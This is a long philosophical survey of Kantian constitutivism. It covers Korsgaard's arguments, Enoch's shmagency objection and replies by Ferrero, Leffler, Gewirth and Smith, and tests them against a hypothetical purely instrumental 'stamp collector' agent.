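Even a law that covers every rational being may fall short of morality. Suppose two people want the same object, and one thinks that wanting it gives her a reason to shoot the other. If she universalises, she has to grant that he has a reason to shoot her, but she can then conclude that they are at war and try to shoot first. Korsgaard therefore needs to show that reasons are public, roughly meaning that one person's reasons are also reasons for other people.

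Korsgaard first considers a single person over time, using an example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to become conservative with age, so he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard says that he treats his older self's reasons as obstacles, not as reasons. He is at war with himself, much as the two people with guns are at war with each other, and so he fails as an agent. She thinks a person remains one agent over time only if the reasons of their past and future selves count as reasons for them now, and that such reasons are already public.

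Garnett replies that a thoroughly virtuous woman might have good evidence that she will later become corrupt. She might then have a duty to bind her future self, as the nobleman does, and public reasons would not prevent this conflict. Korsgaard can say that the virtuous woman would regard her later conduct as irrational, whereas the nobleman only expects to have different values. But a private reason is enough for that judgment. If the nobleman thinks that each nobleman has a reason to provide for his own serfs, he must think that his older self will be irrational to keep the estates, but he need not think that anyone else has a reason to help these serfs.

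Critics find the step to the moral law the weakest part of the theory because the argument has to bring in other people at this point, and a concern for one's own consistency over time doesn't do so. The collector wants the same set this year and next year, so its present and future aims don't conflict, but it can still treat every rival bidder as an obstacle.

Korsgaard also argues that the moral law unifies an agent better than any other principle. One of her examples of disunity is Jeremy, a student who acts on a series of impulses, each of which undoes the one before. He sits down to study for an exam, but he is restless and goes for a walk. He turns into a bookshop to look at a book, meets a friend before he finds it, and goes with him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer and is in too much pain to study.

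Garnett doubts that Jeremy's bad evening shows he is disunified. Jeremy acted all evening on one principle, which was to follow his strongest desire. A better person could have the same evening if the book were a present for his father and the friend were someone he loved. Korsgaard also ranks the tyrant, who pursues something like power with complete single-mindedness, as even less unified than Jeremy, although nothing throws the tyrant off course. Garnett adds that a thing can be unified in one respect and not in another. A republican constitution deliberately separates the powers of government and is not defective for doing so. Korsgaard therefore has to show that the unity morality brings is the same unity that agency requires. If unity means keeping to one course, the collector, like the tyrant, is more unified than most agents.

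### Does valuing anything commit an agent to valuing humanity?

An older argument of Korsgaard's, first published in 1986, starts from the value of ends. It defends Kant's principle that people should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, where "humanity" means the capacity for rational choice. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, reconstructs it in five steps:

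1. Rational agents necessarily represent their ends as objectively good.
2. Nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings.
3. If both claims are true, rational agents necessarily represent their own capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.
4. If they represent it in this way, they should always treat humanity as an end in itself.
5. So rational agents should always treat humanity as an end in itself.

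The third step contains a regress. Suppose someone decides to eat a piece of chocolate and takes this to be good. Its goodness is conditional, since it would have no value if nobody wanted it. Wanting it isn't enough, because a man with gout may want red meat that will only make him ill. Satisfying the desire must also contribute to the person's happiness. But Korsgaard, like Kant, thinks that happiness is good only if the person deserves it, and that he deserves it only if he has a good will. The regress stops there, because a good will is unconditionally good. She regards a good will as the capacity for rational choice, successfully exercised, and concludes that anyone who takes an end to be good must value this capacity. The fourth step extends the conclusion to other people. The chocolate eater values the capacity as such, not as the capacity of somebody who likes chocolate, so consistency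 requires him to respect it wherever he finds it.

Each of the early steps is open to dispute. Some philosophers deny that people always see their ends as good, and others think that some things would be good even if no rational being existed. Kahn, in his earlier paper, accepts the regress but rejects Korsgaard's inference from it that a fully rational choice makes its object good. Suppose someone orders a pizza because he is hungry and will enjoy it, and nobody has stolen the food. The same conditions make the pizza good and the choice rational, so one could just as well say that the pizza's goodness makes the choice rational.

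Kahn's other, more damaging objection is that even if rational choice does confer value, it does so only when people choose correctly. People also use their capacity to choose when they choose badly. Korsgaard might answer that we should protect the capacity because nobody can choose correctly without it. But then the capacity is good only if people use it correctly, and the argument does not say what correct use is. It is compatible with the view that a good will is one that obeys God, and even with the view that Harriet Smith, in Jane Austen's *Emma*, has a good will when she lets Emma Woodhouse run her life.

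The argument does not apply to a collector that simply wants the set. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that people who confer value on the objects of their interests, just because the interests are theirs, show that they value themselves. A creature can pursue an object without conferring value on it, as a dog pursues a ball. The argument has more force against a collector that regards the set as the one thing worth having. This collector cannot ask what condition the set's goodness depends on, but Korsgaard can say that it is still committed to an answer, as people are committed to unnoticed consequences of their beliefs.

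### Clever animals

Korsgaard holds that other animals act too, even though only people choose their principles. Kohler, in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, explains that for her an action is an intelligent movement, in which an animal responds to the way it represents its surroundings. A bat chasing an insect is acting, but a plant turning towards the light is not.

On this account, every action involves an incentive and a principle. An incentive is a representation that already has some motivational pull, such as a hawk's perception of a vole as something to chase. If the incentive alone produced the movement, the hawk would not be the one acting. The hawk's principles are its instincts, which connect what it perceives with a way of responding. Because these instincts belong to the hawk's own nature, the chase is something the whole hawk does. In people, the hypothetical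 and categorical imperatives take the place of instinct. Unlike a frightened rabbit, a frightened person can refuse to treat her fear as a reason to run.

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), Korsgaard notes that many animals learn much of what they know, that some make tools, and that some have local cultural traditions. She uses "intelligence" to mean the capacity to form new connections through learning. In Kohler's summary, an intelligent animal can choose means but not ends. It can choose between two hiding places, for example, but it has no control over what makes hiding seem worth doing.

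Like the animals Raz describes, such a creature is nearly a purely instrumental agent, but it may not have the right kind of beliefs about means. Kahn reports that Korsgaard accepts that animals have beliefs, but thinks that association governs these beliefs and that animals are unaware of the grounds for them. A crow that has learned to dig out grubs with a twig may reach for a twig whenever it sees a rotten log. The collector, by contrast, compares perforations, distrusts a certificate because the dealer has lied before, and changes its mind when the evidence changes.

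For Korsgaard, reason is the capacity to choose between grounds, both for beliefs and for actions. She could therefore argue that if the collector cannot assess its evidence, it is an animal with an unusual instinct and will often buy forgeries. If it can assess its evidence, then on her view it has reason, so it can also ask whether its desire for stamps is a good ground for action. But a creature that can question a certificate is not obviously able to question its love of stamps. Many people who check every figure in their accounts never manage to examine a family loyalty. They may have the ability and not use it, so they do not prove that a creature could have one ability without the other. Korsgaard still needs an argument that any creature able to assess its evidence must also be able to assess its desires.

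Suppose that the collector is possible and that Korsgaard counts it as an agent, as she does the hawk. Its interest in stamps determines what seems worth pursuing, as an instinct does. She might object that instincts are part of how an animal is organised to maintain itself, whereas an interest in stamps doesn't keep the collector alive. But the collector also maintains itself, since it eats, sleeps and earns money in order to go on collecting.

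If the hawk is one agent, then being one agent does not require governing one's own ends. Only a creature that can step back from its desires has to govern its ends, because instinct no longer settles which desire it acts on and it has to unify itself in another way. Korsgaard can still hold all agents to the standard of being efficacious and, in some sense, autonomous. Kohler stresses that this standard applies to animals even though they do not knowingly try to meet it. But a hawk meets it by hunting instinctively, and the collector meets it by collecting. The standard leads towards morality only in agents that choose their principles.

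Korsgaard can therefore call the collector an agent only if she grounds moral norms in self-conscious agency, not in agency as such. This is the reply that moral norms bind only agents of a richer kind. But Kohler reads her as replacing Kant's sharp division between rational action and mere behaviour with a continuum. If the capacity to step back also comes in degrees, it is unclear where on that continuum moral norms begin to apply.

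An agent without obligations may still be owed something. Korsgaard extends the regress argument to animals. She argues that people confer value on many of their interests, such as avoiding pain, simply as sentient beings, so consistency requires them to respect the same interests in other sentient beings. These would include a collector that can suffer. Kahn objects that people might value their animal nature only as the animal nature of a *rational* being. Korsgaard replies that nobody about to lose her reason could honestly say that it did not matter whether someone tortured her afterwards. Kahn thinks some people could. He adds that those who do care may be like people who care what happens to their own corpses, which does not show that they value corpses as such.

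### Unity through plans

Michael Bratman offers an account of how an agent stays unified over time that doesn't mention the moral law. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of larger plans. Suppose a woman decides in May to visit her sister in August. Her plan is incomplete, and she decides later which train to take and what present to bring. Meanwhile, the plan rules out taking a job that would begin in August, and she doesn't reconsider the visit every morning. Plans can guide an agent in this way only if they meet certain norms. They should be consistent with one another and with what the agent believes, they should come to include the necessary means, and they should be reasonably stable.

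These plans connect the woman in May with the woman in August. She packs in August because of what she decided in May, and she made that decision partly because she expected to follow through. In his 2016 lectures, *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, Bratman argued that planning contributes fundamentally to important features of human lives, and discussed self-governance both at a single time and over time. An agent can also have policies about what to take into account when it deliberates. A man might resolve to give no weight to his wish for revenge, and Bratman thinks such policies help settle where a person stands when his desires conflict.

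In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman borrows Korsgaard's idea that a norm can have authority because it survives reflection, but he says that his concern is with "basic plan-theoretic norms" rather than morality. An agent can satisfy all of these norms while pursuing an immoral end, such as poisoning someone.

The collector can do this too. It saves for six years, keeps the last week of May free for the Vienna sale, and makes it a policy to ignore its sleepiness at evening auctions. Its purchases belong together in the same way as the woman's preparations for August. It could even ask whether to go on being a planner, and it would find that planning is the best way to complete the set. It could not ask whether planning was valuable for its own sake, or whether it should plan for some other end. But an agent's actions can form a single project without the agent asking these questions.

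Korsgaard replied to this sort of view in *The Normative Constitution of Agency* (2014), an essay for a volume on Bratman's work. On what she calls a naturalistic conception, someone is an agent when some of his own mental states cause his movements. On a normative conception, he makes himself an agent by following certain laws. She thinks we need both. A natural agent must unify himself before he can count as the cause of his own movements, and he does so by conforming to the laws of reason. On this view, a plan that merely caused the collector's hand to go up would not make the bid the collector's own.

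This reply would succeed against an account that mentioned only causes, but Bratman's planner also follows norms and corrects itself when its plans conflict. Even if Korsgaard is right that an agent needs laws in order to be one agent, the norms of planning might be enough. She would have to show that a planner also needs the categorical imperative. Her argument against particularistic willing does not show this, because a plan or policy already extends beyond a single occasion.

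### Norms from a richer nature than agency

If agency alone yields only norms of planning, a constitutivist can start from a richer description of our nature. Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, points out that constitutivism as such leaves open which description explains the norms that apply to us. Aristotelians start from our nature as human beings, and Humeans from our nature as rational beings in some minimal sense. Kantians usually start from our nature as agents, but Schafer thinks they should start from our possession of reason, understood as one capacity with both theoretical and practical uses.

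Schafer gives several reasons for the change. Reason can explain norms for both belief and action, whereas agency seems able to explain only norms for action. Starting from agency can also make the Kantian seem self-absorbed, as if people were honest mainly to preserve their own unity as agents. Starting from reason also fits Kant's own procedure better. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, people learn what practical reason is through their awareness of the moral law, so Kant starts from beings who already have this awareness. Schafer argues that Kant was not trying to give moral sceptics an argument they would have to accept.

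The collector, which has no such awareness, is therefore not a counterexample to Kant as Schafer reads him. But it does raise the question of whether a creature could have the theoretical use of reason without the practical one. If none could, any creature able to weigh evidence about forgeries could also assess its ends, and Korsgaard would have the argument she needs. Schafer describes reason as a unity, but he also stresses that Kant refuses to derive all our mental powers from a single one, and keeps cognition, feeling and desire separate. These powers form a system in human beings, but some other creature might still combine sharp cognition with desires it can't assess.

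Tenenbaum (2019), in *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, raises a different worry, that constitutivism alienates people from the norms it defends. He traces this to the lack of an adequate account of how the norms of agency relate to people's particular ends. For example, a woman might sit up with her sick brother because he is frightened. If we tell her that she must do so to succeed as an agent, we seem to replace her concern for him with concern about herself.

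Tenenbaum's remedy is to treat the basic principles of practical reason as formal. A formal principle of action would describe the form that willing any end must take. It would not give the woman another end, such as unity, to pursue alongside her brother's comfort, just as a rule of inference does not add a premise to an argument or change its subject. Tenenbaum concludes that constitutivism is best understood as a consequence of this kind of formalism, not as its foundation.

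This would remove the alienation, but it makes the collector harder to classify. If the moral law is the form of all willing, either the collector's pursuit of stamps has that form and the collector is subject to the moral law, or it lacks that form and the collector does not will anything. We cannot determine which from the claim that the principle is formal. The comparison with logic also needs care, because a creature that never drew conclusions from premises could not reason at all, whereas the collector does work out the means to its end. It seems to lack only a concern for whether others could act on its principles too.

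Lavin takes the opposite approach. He thinks the best-known constitutivists assume, roughly, that we learn what agency is by analysing the concept (conceptualism), that its standards are purely formal (formalism), and that they are the same for all agents (absolutism). He explores a constitutivism that rejects all three assumptions but still grounds norms such as those of justice and prudence in our fundamental activity. He also notes that, in her argument about means, Korsgaard takes for granted a requirement that covers every end. One could instead hold that people with certain ends must take certain means, without any general rule about ends and means as such.

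Lavin cites a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which Aristotle says that no single wisdom covers the good of all animals, just as no single medicine treats them all. If agency is like health in this way, the stamp collector and the retired teacher may fall under different standards, and studying what they have in common will not reveal either set of standards. The constitutivist would then have to show that justice is part of the human form of agency, as sight is part of a hawk's health.

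## From 2006: why be a full agent and not a merely instrumental one?

Suppose a constitutivist shows that moral norms apply to every full agent, meaning one that can choose its final ends for reasons as well as plan how to achieve them. David Enoch argued in 2006 that this would still not explain why anyone should obey the norms, because someone could accept every step of the argument and still ask why he should be a full agent.

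### Enoch's objection

Enoch starts from the familiar point that the rules of chess matter only to someone with a reason to play. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates this with a game in which the correct move is to advance a rook, but the player should leave because the building is about to collapse.

Enoch thinks agency works in the same way. If Korsgaard is right that agents must aim at self-constitution, it follows only that anyone with a reason to be an agent has a reason to pursue that aim. The nature of agency cannot also give someone a reason to be an agent. Enoch imagines a sceptic who accepts Korsgaard's theory and answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". This sceptic doesn't care that his movements may not count as actions in Korsgaard's sense.

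The objection applies beyond Korsgaard's theory, because whatever feature a constitutivist chooses, we can describe a being that lacks it. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that a broader category covering both agents and shmagents would not help, because someone could still ask why they should belong to that category, or to any broader one.

Enoch describes the shmagent mainly by what it lacks, so one may wonder whether anything fits the description. If moral norms depend on the ability to choose final ends for reasons, the stamp collector is a concrete example of a shmagent, and we know a good deal about how it behaves.

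But in asking Enoch's question, the collector could ask only whether being able to question its final end would help it complete the set. It probably wouldn't, since a collector with that ability might decide to stop collecting. A human being could also ask whether the ability is worth having for other reasons, because she already has it and can wonder whether to keep it.

### A person who wants to stop questioning her ends

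Suppose a drug would take away a person's ability to assess her final ends without affecting her ability to plan. A cellist considers taking it because she is tired of wondering whether the twenty years she has given to music were worth it.

Ferrero argues that an agent's position differs from a chess player's in two ways. First, agency has what he calls the largest jurisdiction. Anyone who plays chess or practises law is exercising agency, and so is anyone who gives up one activity to take up another. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player who asks whether to go on playing has stepped outside the game, because asking is not a move in chess. Someone who asks whether to remain an agent is still exercising agency, because she is looking for reasons and weighing them.

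Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, as when they fall asleep or commit suicide. He also allows that someone might deliberately turn herself into a wanton, Frankfurt's term for a creature that does not care which desire moves it. But while the cellist is deciding, she follows the standards of agency, and if she takes the drug, she does so for what she considers a good reason. She therefore cannot ask for a reason to be an agent from a position outside agency.

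In the cellist's case, the argument covers more than planning. She is comparing a life in which she can question her devotion to music with one in which she cannot, so she is using the ability she may give up. Any norms that come with this ability apply to her decision. If moral norms are among them, a hired killer who takes the drug to lose his scruples has already done wrong by taking it. But Ferrero leaves open whether constitutivists can derive moral norms. The cellist has to weigh reasons for and against her ends, but she might do so selfishly.

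Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office a prison, and he can sensibly ask whether to stay. People ask similar questions about their agency when they consider a nap or a general anaesthetic. Ferrero can accept this, since he claims that people cannot raise the question from outside agency, not that they cannot leave it.

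*Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) grants that we cannot help being agents but denies that this matters. As *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) reports the argument, "you inescapably do this" no more implies "you should do this" than "you actually do this" does. For example, being unable to stop humming doesn't give someone a duty to hum in tune. Leffler answers on Ferrero's behalf that inescapability shows only that an agent cannot challenge the norms from outside, and that constitutivists can look for another explanation of the norms' authority. This is a fair defence, but it means that Ferrero's argument does not explain that authority.

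Enoch also suggests that a basic norm of agency would undermine itself if it ever required an agent to stop being one. Silverstein replies that any plausible norm will sometimes do this. It can require an exhausted person to sleep, or a soldier to jump on a grenade to save his comrades. Similarly, a code of medical ethics isn't defective if it requires a surgeon whose hands have begun to shake to give up surgery. So constitutivism could be true even if the cellist has excellent reasons to take the drug.

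Enoch also replies that his sceptic is "the embodiment of a problem we face, because of our commitments", rather than a real opponent. If the sceptic contradicts himself by asking for reasons, this shows at most that he is a hypocrite. A man who shouts that nobody should ever shout could still be right. This makes little difference to the cellist, because she can look for an answer using the standards she already has. It matters more for a creature that never had those standards, because someone else can raise the question about it. A doctor who could give the collector the missing ability might ask, without contradicting herself, whether the collector has any reason to want it.

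### A creature that was never anything else

Suppose the collector has been purely instrumental all its life. When it asks whether to have an operation that might damage its memory, it uses its ability to reason about means. Ferrero's argument shows that it cannot deliberate its way out of planning without planning. But the collector has no ability to assess final ends, so only thin agency is inescapable for it.

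Ferrero might object that his notion of agency is not thin. He defines it as the capacity to shape one's conduct by appreciating reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. The collector can do this about means. It can explain that it sold its furniture because it needed money for an auction, but it can't explain why the set is worth having. The definition leaves open whether an agent must be able to give the second kind of explanation. If not, the collector is an agent and the definition is fairly thin. If so, the collector is outside agency and did not get there by deliberating.

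Evan Tiffany turned this difficulty, a form of the problem of the thin basis, into a dilemma. As Leffler explains, Tiffany agrees that nobody can raise the sceptical question from outside agency, but he thinks constitutivists use "agency" in two senses. They use a thin notion, such as the ability to act for reasons, to argue that we cannot escape agency, and a much richer one to derive norms. They should use the same notion for both. If it is thin enough to include the collector, agency may bring norms about taking means and keeping plans consistent, but these permit the collector to kill for a stamp. If it is rich enough to bring moral norms, the collector is not an agent and so escapes them.

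Leffler thinks this begs the question. Korsgaard argues that acting involves a commitment to the categorical imperative from the start; she does not add it to a minimal agent. She can also treat animals as a very different kind of agent. Without an independent argument for several relevant kinds of agency, Tiffany has only assumed that Korsgaard is wrong. The collector could be the basis for that argument, since it plans far better than any animal and still lacks the commitment. But this works only if such a collector is possible and its planning counts as agency, and Korsgaard would not accept both. The dilemma therefore depends on the dispute about what reasoning about means involves, so it cannot settle that dispute.

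Leffler's own version of the objection lets constitutivists define agency as they like. He imagines Martians whose behavior comes from pairs of beliefs and desires, as on the standard Humean theory, and Saturnians with single mental states that both represent the world and move them to act. Neither psychology involves universal principles, so on Korsgaard's theory neither Martians nor Saturnians are agents. But the Martians are intelligent and well informed. They notice facts that seem to favour one course or another, weigh them against each other, and reach an overall conclusion, so what guides them looks just like reasons.

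If the Martians have reasons, Korsgaard cannot explain those reasons by the nature of agency, because on her theory Martians are not agents. Leffler infers that her explanation is probably wrong for human beings too, since we should explain the same phenomenon in the same way wherever it occurs. Silverstein holds that only agents can ask for reasons for action, because only agents can act. Leffler replies that the Martians do something so much like acting that it makes sense for them to ask for reasons too. They would be subject to different norms if they became agents, which surely matters from their point of view.

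The collector resembles a Martian with a single final desire. For the collector, a dealer's honesty counts in favour of buying from him and may outweigh a slightly higher price. But Leffler is concerned with reasons that have normative force, by which he means reasons that people may not ignore just because they happen to want something else. The collector's reasons seem to last only as long as its interest in stamps. If so, they lack this force, and a constitutivist can leave a simpler theory to explain them.

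Leffler would have a better case with a Martian that took some ends to be worth pursuing regardless of what it wanted. But that Martian would seem able to assess its ends, and Korsgaard would argue that this already commits it to universal principles. Leffler is right that it would take a lot of argument to show that beliefs and desires require such principles. His objection is therefore strongest against theories on which every agent is committed to the categorical imperative. It is weaker against a theory on which an agent need only be able to choose its ends for reasons, because his more sophisticated Martians may have that ability.

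A constitutivist could also answer that the Martians don't matter if human beings cannot become like them. Leffler accepts that we may be unable to change, but he still wants one explanation that covers everything that has reasons. Lavin would reject this demand because he thinks that different kinds of agents have different standards. On his view, the Martians don't threaten a theory of human morality, but the theory can no longer claim that moral norms come from agency as such.

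### Does anyone need a reason to be an agent?

Hille Paakkunainen argues that the whole debate rests on a mistake, because constitutivism does not require that there be a reason to be an agent. If such a reason came from something other than agency, constitutivists could no longer claim to explain all reasons by the nature of agency. If it came from agency, it would be one more of the reasons they were trying to explain, so it could not help to explain the rest. And if there is no reason to be an agent, agents may still have reasons to keep promises or help a neighbour, just as someone who lives in a city may owe its taxes even if he had no reason to move there.

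This is a good answer for the cellist. She is already a full agent, so the norms of full agency apply to her without her needing a reason to be one. The answer also means nobody has to persuade the collector to become a full agent. But the collector is like someone who has never lived in the city. The constitutivist has to accept that the norms don't apply to it, unless they also apply to creatures that lack full agency.

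Paakkunainen's positive proposal might extend them. Leffler describes it as the view that features of agency can ground reasons even for someone who lacks those features. He notes that it relies on the idea of being good as a member of a kind. On this view, the collector might have reason to do what a good agent would do.

Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, doubts that reasons follow from this kind of goodness. Cotton makes bad knives, but a knife-maker has a reason to use steel only if someone needs a knife that cuts, and the reason then comes from that need. Silverstein also judges that his wife would make a terrible assassin, and he doesn't think any less of her for it. Similarly, we could call the collector a poor agent without implying that it has reason to do anything differently.

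Treating agency as a matter of degree makes the problem worse. Korsgaard says an action that unifies its agent poorly is less of an action. Silverstein points out that her standard applies only to actions, so the less something counts as an action, the less the standard applies to it. If the collector barely counts as an agent because it cannot govern its ends, it is also barely open to criticism for this failure.

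Other constitutivists start from an aim. J. David Velleman holds that every action aims partly at the agent's understanding of what he is doing, and he derives a standard of correctness for actions from this aim. Silverstein accepts that an aim determines what counts as success. For example, if a man aims to throw a ball of paper into a bin, he succeeds if it lands there. But this doesn't show that he ought to throw it in. To conclude that, we need a principle such as "people ought to pursue their aims." This principle is itself a norm, and constitutivists wanted to explain all practical norms without assuming any.

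Silverstein thinks constitutivists can solve the problem by saying what reasons are. If reasons for action simply are considerations that bear on the success of practical reasoning, then the aim of practical reasoning determines which considerations are reasons, and no further principle is needed.

The implications of Silverstein's proposal for the collector depend on what practical reasoning aims at. If it aims at understanding one's own conduct, the collector would have genuine reasons. Its bids make sense to it as steps towards a complete set, but so would poisoning the owner of the last stamp, which means its reasoning could succeed without any concern for the owner. If practical reasoning has an aim that only full agents can have, the collector does not reason practically and has no reasons for action, not even a reason to bid. The proposal shows how constitutivists could get from facts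 about agency to reasons, but it does not give the collector moral reasons in either case.

### Is full agency better?

Some philosophers answer Enoch by saying that a certain kind of agency is valuable. Leffler calls such views partial constitutivism, because they use a value to justify being that kind of agent and then explain other norms by that kind of agency. His examples include Bratman's recent work and Smith's view that our reasons depend on what ideally functioning versions of ourselves would want. An ideal agent could be the source of reasons even for creatures that are far from ideal, so these views might cover the Martians and the stamp collector.

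Leffler objects that the value of agency may not give us reason to prefer agency to things much like it. The sharpest knife is the best, but a person cutting bread needs only one that is sharp enough. Someone who wants advice might likewise be satisfied with what a good enough version of himself would want, and it is unclear why only the ideal version should count.

Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, clarifies the point with an example. Suppose we should be committed to the categorical imperative because this commitment makes people happier. Suppose also that a murderer comes to the door every Tuesday to ask whether your friend is inside, and the categorical imperative forbids lying to him. Someone committed to it every day except Tuesday would make people happier than someone always committed to it. On Korsgaard's theory she would be a shmagent, so in this case the value of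 happiness favours shmagency.

The ability to assess ends is easier to defend than commitment to a fixed principle. Someone with this ability can notice that her principle is about to get a friend killed and ask whether to keep following it. The collector could never notice that its stamps had stopped being worth the trouble. This advantage gives most people a good reason to refuse the cellist's drug. It doesn't show that the drug is always a bad choice, since some people might live better without their doubts, or that anyone who assesses her ends will be moral.

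### Does the problem reach the norm about means?

Tiffany's dilemma leaves room for thin agency to bring some weak norms with it, and the instrumental principle is the obvious candidate. Leffler argues in a 2024 paper that constitutivists cannot explain why even coherence norms like this one have authority. If he is right, then even setting morality aside, they have trouble explaining why the collector should take the means to its own end.

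One account Leffler criticizes is Nicholas Southwood's, on which norms of coherence come from having a standpoint. A standpoint is the set of beliefs, desires, goals and values that determines what matters to a person. Leffler imagines Mercurians, who are intelligent but change their goals with every fashion and for no reason, so nothing really matters to them. They take the means to their goals often enough to survive, but only because their desires draw their attention to whatever would satisfy them. They have no separate disposition to be coherent. If norms of coherence come from having a standpoint, those norms do not apply to Mercurians, but Leffler thinks they should.

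The collector, by contrast, has cared about the same thing for years, so it has a standpoint if anyone does, and Southwood's account seems to apply to it fully. But Leffler also has an example that does not involve fickle goals, in which creatures follow the usual norm about means except at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. Suppose a second collector is like this, and an auction closes at that time. It still wants the stamp and knows that it must bid, but it doesn't bid, which seems irrational. On Leffler's argument, however, a constitutivist cannot explain why the usual norm applies to the second collector, because a different norm constitutes its agency.

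A constitutivist can answer that having ends requires only a general tendency to take the means to them, and that the norm applies to everything with this tendency. The second collector saves, studies and bids the rest of the week, so it clearly has ends, and its failure on Tuesday morning is a fault. This reply does not show that the collector has a *reason* to bid, but we may be able to call it incoherent without showing that.

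Appealing to the value of coherence would be less reliable. Leffler describes a burglar who will kill your family unless you are irrational, in which case it is better to be irrational. If the burglar threatened to burn the album instead, the collector would have good instrumental grounds to make itself temporarily incoherent.

The Mercurians remain the harder case, because it is unclear whether they have even a general tendency to take the means to their goals. When a Mercurian wants something and overlooks an obvious way to get it, it may have violated a norm, or its desire may merely have failed to draw its attention to the means. The same doubt arose about Hume's agent, whose desire for an end might fail to spread to the means.

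## 1978 to 2024: attempts to derive morality from instrumental agency itself

Tiffany's dilemma assumes that thin agency commits an agent at most to taking the means to its ends and keeping its plans consistent. Some philosophers think it also commits an agent to morality, so that even the stamp collector is committed to respecting other people. If they are right, the second premise of the argument from possibility is false, because it limits moral norms to agents that can choose their final ends for reasons.

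### Gewirth: from needing something to having a right to it

Alan Gewirth made the best-known attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argues from the agent's own point of view, and claims that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept each step or contradict himself:

1. I do X for end E.
2. E is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for E, or for any other end.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
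5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth uses "good" to mean only that the agent thinks the end worth acting for, by whatever standard it uses. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through one's own choices, and well-being covers life, health and the other general conditions of successful action. Even someone who intends suicide must be alive to carry it out. The collector can accept the third and fourth steps as claims about means, since it can't bid if it is dead or locked up.

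The last two steps extend the right to others. If the collector says that it has the right only because it collects stamps, it must grant that it would lose the right if a fever gave it some other purpose. But the first five steps don't depend on what the purpose is, so it would have to claim the right after the fever too. Having purposes is therefore enough to have the right, and since the owner of the last stamp also has purposes, the owner has the right too.

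Most critics attack the fifth step. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that rights, unlike needs, depend on socially established rules, which some societies have lacked. This objection is not decisive, because people can claim rights that their society doesn't recognise, as slaves have done. Bernard Williams's objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) is harder to answer. He argued that an agent that needs its freedom will want others not to interfere, and will resist them if they do, but doesn't have to hold that they *ought* not to interfere, because it need not think of itself as making rules for anyone.

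Gewirth replies that the agent cannot stop there. If it denies that others ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone, it grants that they may take these things away. It then grants that it may be without them, which contradicts the fourth step. He adds that he has not assumed any morality, because the right in the fifth step is only prudential, since the agent claims it on the basis of its own needs.

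Chess suggests that there is no contradiction. A player can think that she must keep her queen in order to win and also that her opponent is free to take it. A defender of Gewirth could answer that the player can lose her queen and play again tomorrow, whereas an agent that loses its freedom and well-being cannot pursue anything. But two shipwrecked men may each need the only plank, and each can think that he must have it and that the other does no wrong in grabbing it. Higher stakes give an agent more reason to defend itself, but they don't show that it must judge other people's conduct by its own needs. Until someone shows this, the collector can stop at the fourth step.

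### Smith: what an ideal agent would want

Michael Smith argues from what it is to be a good agent. He accepts an account of action, which he traces to Hume, on which an agent acts when a final desire and a belief about how to satisfy it combine to move its body. Smith adds Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind with constitutive standards. Burglars are an example, since a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught. Pebbles don't qualify because no pebble is better than another at being a pebble.

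Smith thinks agents are also a goodness-fixing kind. A good agent knows the world it lives in and realises its final desires there. An ideal agent fully has and exercises the capacities to do both across a wide range of possible circumstances. Smith argues in four steps that this standard leads to morality, even though a poisoner could apparently meet it.

The first step is that the two capacities can conflict. Suppose the collector also wanted, for its own sake, to believe that its rarest stamp was genuine. A collector perfectly good at realising this desire would hold the belief even if it were false, which a collector perfectly good at knowing the world would not do. A follower of Hume can reply that ideal agents have to trade one capacity against the other. Smith thinks that a more coherent mind is a more ideal one, so we should prefer an account of the ideal agent that removes the conflict.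 The conflict would disappear if the agent had a desire not to interfere with its own capacity for knowledge, and this desire overrode any wish to believe particular things.

Next, Smith extends this desire over time. An agent is less than ideal now if it is about to corrupt its future beliefs or arranges to frustrate whatever it may later want. An ideal agent therefore also wants to preserve its future capacities and leave itself free to use them.

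The third step brings in other people. An agent directly controls only its present beliefs and desires, but it can affect both its own later ones and other people's. Smith sees no deep difference between an agent's relationship to its later self and its relationship to other people, and concludes that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care about its own future capacities and not about everyone's. Every ideal agent therefore has two overriding desires, to *help* others have these capacities and *not to interfere* with their use of them.

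Finally, Smith connects actual agents to the ideal one by defining what is good relative to an agent as whatever its ideal counterpart would want. In his view, evidence that something is good in this sense is a reason to want it for its own sake. So the collector has reason to want to help and not interfere, although none of its current desires would lead it to want these things.

Familiar moral rules follow. In one of Smith's examples, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays at home because he doesn't feel like going. He has interfered with both of her capacities, because he led her to believe something false and her wish to spend the evening with him had no chance of success. A collector that tells a rival the wrong date for an auction does the same.

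One might object that the collector's capacities never conflict, because it actually wants only stamps. Smith replies that an ideal agent must also function well in circumstances where it has other desires. This is reasonable, since a fever could change what the collector wants. But it supports only a concern for the collector's own capacities, which murdering the owner need not damage.

### Is a good agent like a good missile?

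Bukoski raised several objections in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016). Lindeman restates them and answers on Smith's behalf in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, though she is not convinced that his project succeeds.

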